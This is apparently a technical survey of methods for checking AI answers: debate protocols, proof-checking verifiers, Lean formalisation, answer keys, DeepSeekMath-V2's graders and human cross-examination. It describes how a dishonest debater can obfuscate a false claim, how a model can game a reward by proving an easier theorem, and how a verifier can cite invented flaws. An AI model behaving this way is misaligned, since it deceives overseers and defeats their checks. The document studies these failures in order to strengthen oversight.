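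*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about prime numbers, which it credits to Barnes (2020). The example uses a number like 8,051, which is 83 times 97, but hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but doesn't find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these statements is false. But to identify a false one, the honest debater would have to locate a factor, which nobody can do in a reasonable time. Whichever range the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater splits that range again.

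This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and such arguments arose in Barnes's experiments without anyone planning them. One response is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2024. Both debaters have limited computing power, and the judge needs to ask a person only a small, fixed number of questions. But the debaters must write out the full argument in a form a person could judge. For a large change to a program, that means documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

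Prover–estimator debate keeps the splitting but changes the second debater's job:

1. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. He doesn't have to find the false one.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim. At the last level, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

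Alice is rewarded for correctly identifying Bob's errors, and Bob loses what she gains. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, where Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, he will be off by at most 0.01. Her obfuscation gets her almost no reward, because she is now the one who has to find the mistake.

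Honest arguments succeed under two assumptions. The first is that the honest prover can answer every subclaim that comes up. The second is stability, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, for some fixed number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most of them did. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn this claim, which gives ρ = 4.

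Mathematical proofs are much less stable. If a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims to be true, ρ equals q, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise less work than writing out the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than q. When every available argument is unstable, Bob can defeat a correct claim by expressing slight doubt about every subclaim. This errs on the side of safety, because the protocol rejects a correct claim rather than accepting a false one.

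The guarantees also require a lot of computation and very precise estimates. Bob's computation grows with 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and d = 10, that is about one four-millionth, and Bob's estimates would have to be more precise than this for Alice to benefit from honesty. Ordinary training seems unlikely to pick up such a small incentive.

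The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since proposed another protocol, simpler to run and analyse, for the same class of stable problems.

### Doing without the second prover

Chen and colleagues show that a similar stability can make a second prover unnecessary. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the prover's calculation uses 10,000 human judgements and its result stays the same if up to 1% of them are wrong. To change the result, a cheating prover has to falsify more than 100 judgements. If the verifier picks 500 of the questions at random and asks a person to answer them, it has less than a 1% chance of missing all the false answers.

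The hard part is ensuring that the list of judgements belongs to the calculation, since later questions may depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues make the prover send a checksum, a short summary of the list, before it learns which entries the verifier will check, so that it cannot adjust the list afterwards.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers being right, the verifier has to check them all.

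This limits one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. One bad clause among 1,000 makes the contract bad, so the verdict isn't robust. They suggest asking several people about the same point and taking the majority answer. That would protect against a careless reader, but the verifier might still need to look at nearly every clause to find the bad one. The method is better suited to questions where evidence accumulates, like the drug studies, than to questions where a single flaw determines the answer.

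### Does debate help real judges?

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three such studies from 2023 and 2024. Human and AI judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

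These comparisons may overstate the benefit of debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen makes consultancy artificially weak. In several earlier studies, the debaters could also read a text that the judge couldn't, so debate may have helped mainly by giving the judge quotations from it.

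In their own experiment, the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. In consultancy, one model solved the problem and argued for its solution. Debate added a critic, which then agreed or disagreed. Nobody told either model which side to take. The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored the judges, giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and calculated how much debate improved on consultancy.

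| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the three pairs that improved and the two that didn't. In the pairs that improved, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic joined, taking the criticism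 as testimony and summarising it. This explanation is promising but not established, because it rests on only five pairs.

In their experiments, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism gave nearly all of the benefit. In their preliminary tests with one model, letting the judge ask questions didn't significantly improve its accuracy either.

That doesn't contradict the theory, since the verifier in the graph example relies on one carefully designed question that depends on a secret coin toss. Elasky and colleagues' judges weren't trained in what to ask, whereas Hammond and Adam-Day's small graph verifiers were, and they learned to use the prover's answers.

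## Who or what decides that an answer is correct?

Hammond and Adam-Day's small graph verifiers learned to send useful queries because the researchers already knew which graphs matched and could mark every verdict right or wrong. Any verifier that learns needs a source of correct verdicts, and it can learn the source's mistakes. The safest source is a checking rule that somebody has proved sound. Most tasks have no such rule, so researchers instead use lists of known answers, the judgement of other models, or people who question the prover directly.

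### Models that prove their answers to a fixed program

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train only the prover. A person writes the verifier program by hand and proves mathematically that no prover can make it accept a wrong answer with a probability above some small number s. The prover gives an answer, and the program may then question it for several rounds before accepting or rejecting the answer. This setup differs from the interactive proofs that Goldwasser helped to define in 1985 mainly in that the prover is a neural network that has to be trained.

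Soundness is a property of the program, and it covers every question and every prover, even one that has read the program's code. Amit and colleagues measure the model's success only on average, as the probability β that it answers a randomly drawn question and gets the program to accept the answer. They call this verifiability. Since the program accepts wrong answers with probability at most s, the model must be right on at least a fraction β − s of the questions.

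A model's average accuracy doesn't establish whether a particular answer is correct. In the paper's example, Bob asks a chatbot an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows the chatbot scores 90% on algebra tests, but he can't tell whether this answer is among the correct 90%. If a sound program accepts the chatbot's proof, he no longer needs to know the test score. If the program rejects the proof, he can ask again or look elsewhere.

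The experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both exactly. For 8,051 and 7,387, it is 83. The proof consists of two more numbers, called Bézout coefficients, which combine the original pair to give the answer:

12 × 7,387 − 11 × 8,051 = 83

A number that divides both 7,387 and 8,051 must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 83 and can't be larger. The verifier then only has to check this sum and confirm that 83 divides both numbers. A wrong answer has no such proof. To prove that the answer was 1, for example, a prover would need coefficients that gave 1, but every combination of these two numbers is a multiple of 83. In this experiment, s is therefore zero.

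The program gives only a yes or no at the end, which is too little for ordinary gradient training, so the researchers devised two methods:

- In transcript learning, they collect records of exchanges that the program accepted, and the model learns to reproduce the prover's side of them.
- In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answer and proof, and the training algorithm changes its weights only if the program accepts.

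Reinforcement learning needs no example proofs, but a model learns nothing from it if none of its proofs are ever accepted. The researchers therefore used transcript learning first.

The researchers also tried adding intermediate steps to the examples. For 8,051 and 7,387, these are the steps of Euclid's method: dividing 8,051 by 7,387 leaves 664, dividing 7,387 by 664 leaves 83, and 83 divides 664 exactly. The model writes some of these steps before its proof, and the verifier sees only the proof. All the models were tiny, with 6.3 million parameters, and they were tested on 1,000 pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

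| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with rough work | 98.6% | 96.0% |

(The paper's text gives 79.3% where its table has 78.3%.)

After plain transcript learning, the model gave correct answers that it could not prove on almost 39% of the pairs. On those, a user would be no better off than Bob. Including rough work closed most of the gap in 100,000 training steps, whereas reinforcement learning took four million steps and closed less of it. This supports Kim and Lee's suspicion that a single prover does worse when it can't work privately, although finding a pair of coefficients is very different from writing a readable solution. Learning to prove answers lowered accuracy by only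 about one percentage point.

Some pairs of numbers need more steps of Euclid's method than the training examples showed. Every model proved more answers than it could have by carrying out only the steps it had seen.

Example proofs can be hard to obtain, but one remedy is to start with a proof and construct a question that it answers. Some proofs that a number p is prime use the prime factors of p − 1, which are hard to find when p is large. But it is easy to pick some primes, multiply them, add one, and test whether the result is prime. For instance, 2 × 3 × 7 + 1 is 43, which is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns specific to the procedure that generated them instead of a general skill.

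They also prove that transcript learning works in principle. The number of examples it needs grows with the square of the length of the prover's messages, so a proof system with messages half as long needs about a quarter as many. The theorem assumes that every small improvement during training leads towards the best solution, which isn't true for large neural networks.

Training against a sound program has a large advantage over training against a learned verifier. However long the prover trains, wrong answers earn essentially no reward, so it can't learn to fool the program, provided the code has no bugs to exploit. According to Amit and colleagues, the widely used method of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is an implementation of their method. The training loop is similar, but in mathematics the "verifier" has often just compared the final answer with a known one, as it did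 for DeepSeek's R1. A user with a new question can't run that check because they don't have the known answer.

The main limitation is that each kind of question needs its own program and, with present methods, its own trained model. In theory, interactive proofs exist for a huge range of claims, but they require someone to write down exactly what counts as correct, which nobody can do for a request such as "make this website easier to use".

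### Proof assistants and what they leave open

Lean avoids part of this limitation, because one program can check proofs about primes, fluids or graphs, as long as the claim and the proof are written in its language. Translating them used to be slow but is getting faster. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution.

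The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 show how much depends on this step. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given its model roughly 4,000 problems and warned that some of the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three papers affected by a sign error within 24 hours of the release. Mint reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts because of problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations.

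According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that Lean hasn't checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't work out how often the model produces a confident proof that is wrong.

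Even when Lean accepts a proof, somebody has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a programmer defines "n is composite" as "there are whole numbers a and b such that a × b = n", and forgets to require that both are greater than 1. Lean will then accept 1 × 8,053 as a proof that 8,053 is composite, although it is prime. Rechecking the proof won't reveal the mistake, because the proof is valid under the wrong definition.

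A careful reader would notice the omission in a definition this short within seconds. But a theorem in modern mathematical physics may rest on hundreds of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can make the theorem weaker than it sounds. That is why the physicists who reviewed the Yang–Mills proof concentrated on the statement instead of the million lines of code. The statement should also come from someone other than the prover, because a model that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof could get the reward by stating and proving an easier theorem that resembles the real one.

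A formal check also doesn't show that the written version is correct or make it readable. The Lean code for Navier–Stokes compiled even though it didn't match the paper, and Hindustan Times describes many of the AI labs' recent papers as almost impenetrable to human readers. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, as saying he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

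### When the answer key is wrong

Checkability training uses an answer key instead of a proof to decide whether an answer is correct. A key is much easier to produce because it needs only the final answers, but keys contain mistakes, which affect the game in odd ways.

Suppose the answer key gives the age of Shawna's father as 36, when he is really 45. A solution that ends in 45 then counts as wrong, so the sneaky prover can earn a high reward by solving the problem correctly, while the helpful prover can earn one only by arguing convincingly for 36. The next verifier, trained on these solutions, learns to give good arithmetic a low score. A few such problems among thousands probably do little harm, and Kirchner and colleagues' synthetic problems caused no obvious damage. But a high rate of errors would train the verifier to reject the solutions it should accept.

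For computer programs, the "key" is usually a set of tests, and a program counts as correct if it passes them all. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 software problems that companies had used for years to compare their models. Human programmers had already screened these problems. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and in at least 59.4% of them, the tests rejected correct solutions.

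These 138 problems were the most suspicious ones, so the rate for the whole collection is probably lower. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, which is about 16% of the collection even if all the others are perfect. In a prover–verifier game on problems like these, many honest, working programs would fail the tests. The helpful prover could earn its reward in those cases only by guessing the unstated details the tests require.

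Grading with a final-answer key also produces the opposite error, because it accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning. Many problems can't have a key at all, such as those that ask for a proof and so have no final answer to compare. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research-level problems of this kind, at least a couple of which had been open for years before the experts who set them solved them. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

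### Doing without labels

Kirchner and colleagues, whose own experiments depended on labels, suggested three possible substitutes for them: consistency, convincingness, and transfer from subjects where labels exist.

One could use consistency to judge correctness by sampling many solutions to a problem and treating the most common answer as correct. This works when correct attempts agree and incorrect ones give many different answers, but it fails when most attempts make the same mistake. If a model usually fails to add yesterday's 42 books to today's 126, the most common answer will be 126, and training will reward that answer and penalize the attempts that got 168. Using several different models helps less than one might expect, because models that are wrong often give the same wrong answer.

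Judging correctness by convincingness means labeling a solution correct if the verifier gives it a high score. This risks circularity, because a wrong solution that fooled the verifier would be labeled correct, and the next verifier would learn to score it even higher. When the labels come from known answers instead, each new verifier can learn from the tricks that fooled the last one.

With transfer, the verifier learns in a subject that has labels, such as arithmetic, and then judges solutions in one that doesn't, such as legal argument. It may have learned to look for gaps in reasoning, which would be useful in both subjects, or to look for equations. Without any labels in the new subject, nobody could tell which. Having experts judge a small set of cases would at least reveal a serious failure, and it takes the least effort of the available precautions.

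### A grader for proofs

DeepSeek has gone furthest in combining these ideas on hard problems. It avoided neural judges when training its R1 model because models learn to exploit them. Later the same year, in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a neural judge to assess mathematical proofs, then used it to reward a model for writing them.

A model wrote proofs for 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions. Experts graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The verifier then learned to list the faults in a proof and predict its grade. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's grade and s′ was the verifier's.

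This reward lets a verifier earn full marks by giving the right grade for a made-up reason. If a proof deserves 0 because it divides by zero, the verifier can give it 0 and cite an arithmetic error that isn't there. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier lists are real and justify the grade. They trained it on experts' assessments of the verifier's reports, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that an invented problem earned little or nothing. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured this quality, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it.

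The model that writes the proofs, called the generator, also has to grade its own work. At first it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The researchers therefore made honesty part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × verifier's grade for the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the model's own grade × quality of its self-assessment

The accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the two grades. If the self-assessment is otherwise of full quality, the rewards come out like this:

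| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model with a bad proof gets a higher reward for admitting the flaw (0.24) than for calling the proof perfect (0), and a still higher one for repairing it before submitting. This is a good alternative to a sneaky prover because nobody has to train a model to deceive. But it rewards agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only if the verifier is right. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof 1, a model that notices and reports the flaw gets 0.76, while one that says nothing gets 1.

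As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find and expert grading became slow, so Shao and colleagues automated the grading. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every report of a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough reports, the proof received the lowest grade in those reports. If no attempt found a genuine problem, the proof received a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. The researchers report that its grades agreed well with those of experts, but they don't say how well.

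Repeated checking is good at finding flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each check has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, and the checks are independent, all 64 will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, 64 checks are no better than one, and the bad proof enters the training data labelled as perfect. Using convincingness as a label is circular in this way, although the meta-verifier and the experts' original grades make the problem less severe.

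The best evidence that the system worked comes from recent competitions, because human experts graded the results:

| Competition | Problems | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (American undergraduates) | 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results were good enough for gold medals, and the highest human score on the Putnam was 75%. The researchers used a lot of computation. They started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times, and then refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Every problem that the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it could typically identify the errors in its own proof.

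Shao and colleagues also report that their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, on 91 easier problems. That comparison deserves much less weight because their own verifier graded the answers, and only their model had been trained to score well with it.

### How far the game itself has been tested

DeepSeek's method is the closest thing to prover–verifier training on very hard mathematics, but it has no prover that tries to fool the verifier, and its verifier isn't weaker than its prover. The researchers start each prover from the verifier's weights, and the final model both writes and checks proofs. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, training with an equally strong verifier produced accurate provers whose solutions were hard to follow. Shao and colleagues' experts confirmed that DeepSeek's proofs were right, but nobody measured how easy they were to check.

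The tests of the full game used easier problems. Kirchner and colleagues and Kim and Lee both used grade-school mathematics. Hammond and Adam-Day's verifiers judged short Python programs, which is closer to a practical use, but their experiment measured accuracy, not legibility to people. The models in all three studies date from 2024 or earlier. We can't tell from this work whether checkability training would make a 2026 frontier model's research proofs readable, and those are the proofs mathematicians are now complaining about.

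Training that makes arithmetic solutions easy to check may not do the same for harder subjects. A small verifier could follow arithmetic once the prover wrote out every line, but a reader who doesn't know algebraic geometry may be unable to follow a proof in it, however clearly each line is written. A verifier that did know the field might no longer be weak enough to need the explanation.

### A person who asks the questions

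A user who has no checking rule, answer key or trustworthy judge can still cross-examine the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives conditions under which this cross-examination amounts to a proof, even if the user sometimes makes mistakes.

Its running example is a conference schedule that a language model claims is free of conflicts. An organiser picks a requirement, such as that a speaker can attend both of her sessions, and asks the model for the relevant entries. If one session runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the other from 10:15 to 10:45, the claim is false and the review ends. If the entries meet the requirement, the organiser gains some evidence for the claim and may ask another question. The organiser rejects the claim if they run out of time or energy before collecting enough evidence.

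To decide how much is enough, suppose that a correctly performed check lets a false claim pass with probability at most q, and that the person performs it correctly with probability at least c. The chance that a false claim survives the check is then at most:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, and each successful check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of being fooled. With δ = 5%, for example, the evidence has to reach 20. The paper proves that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the model says and however it adapts to earlier questions.

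True claims have to survive too. A single failed check leads to rejection, so every additional question is another chance for the model to answer badly or for the person to slip. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is the product, over all the checks, of the probability that the model answers adequately and the probability that the person checks correctly. If both are 98% and δ is 5%, the results depend heavily on how revealing each check is:

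| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Successful checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 30% |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 82% |

The schedule is a poor use of the method. If it has ten requirements and only one is violated, a random question exposes the conflict one time in ten, so the organiser needs 30 successful checks. Checking all ten requirements in order takes ten checks, lets a false claim through at most 2% of the time, and accepts a true one at least 67% of the time. A longer list doesn't make random checking more worthwhile, because the number of random checks needed grows with the list.

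Random questions are useful when a false claim is wrong in many places, or when a clever test makes a few errors as easy to catch as many. The paper mentions Freivalds' test, which checks the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose the model claims that A × B = C. The verifier tosses a coin for each column of B and adds up the columns that came up heads. It multiplies A by this sum and compares the result with the sum of the same columns of C. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. In one of the paper's calculations, five randomised checks of a matrix product met both error targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same effort did not. The calculation relied on assumptions about how mentally demanding each task would be.

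The guarantee therefore rests on several numbers that somebody has to supply for each task:

- the chance that a check exposes a false claim, whatever the model answers
- the chance that the person carries out the check correctly, after any possible answer
- the chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer
- the number of checks that the person can manage before getting too tired.

Ordinary follow-up questions usually don't have such numbers. A person may ask why a step is true and find the explanation helpful, but it counts as clarification, not evidence. A person who wants to follow up suspicions can mix those questions with random checks, but will need more rounds. In the example with checks that work half the time, using a random check in only half of the rounds raises the number of successful rounds needed from 5 to 11.

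The first of these numbers is the hardest to get for a long research proof, because the error may be in one line among thousands and nobody knows how likely a given question is to lead to it. Chen and colleagues' single-prover method has the same weakness, since it too works only if a wrong conclusion requires many false statements.

No person has yet tried the protocol in a published test. The paper reports simulations in which one language model questioned another about graduate-level science and the very difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. But when the researchers told the other model to defend wrong answers, the questioner rejected most of them.

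Earlier experiments with people are not very encouraging. In a 2020 study that the paper describes, Saunders and colleagues gave each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. If people differ that much on a single step, it will be hard to justify any particular value of c, which must be chosen before the first question for the theorem to apply.
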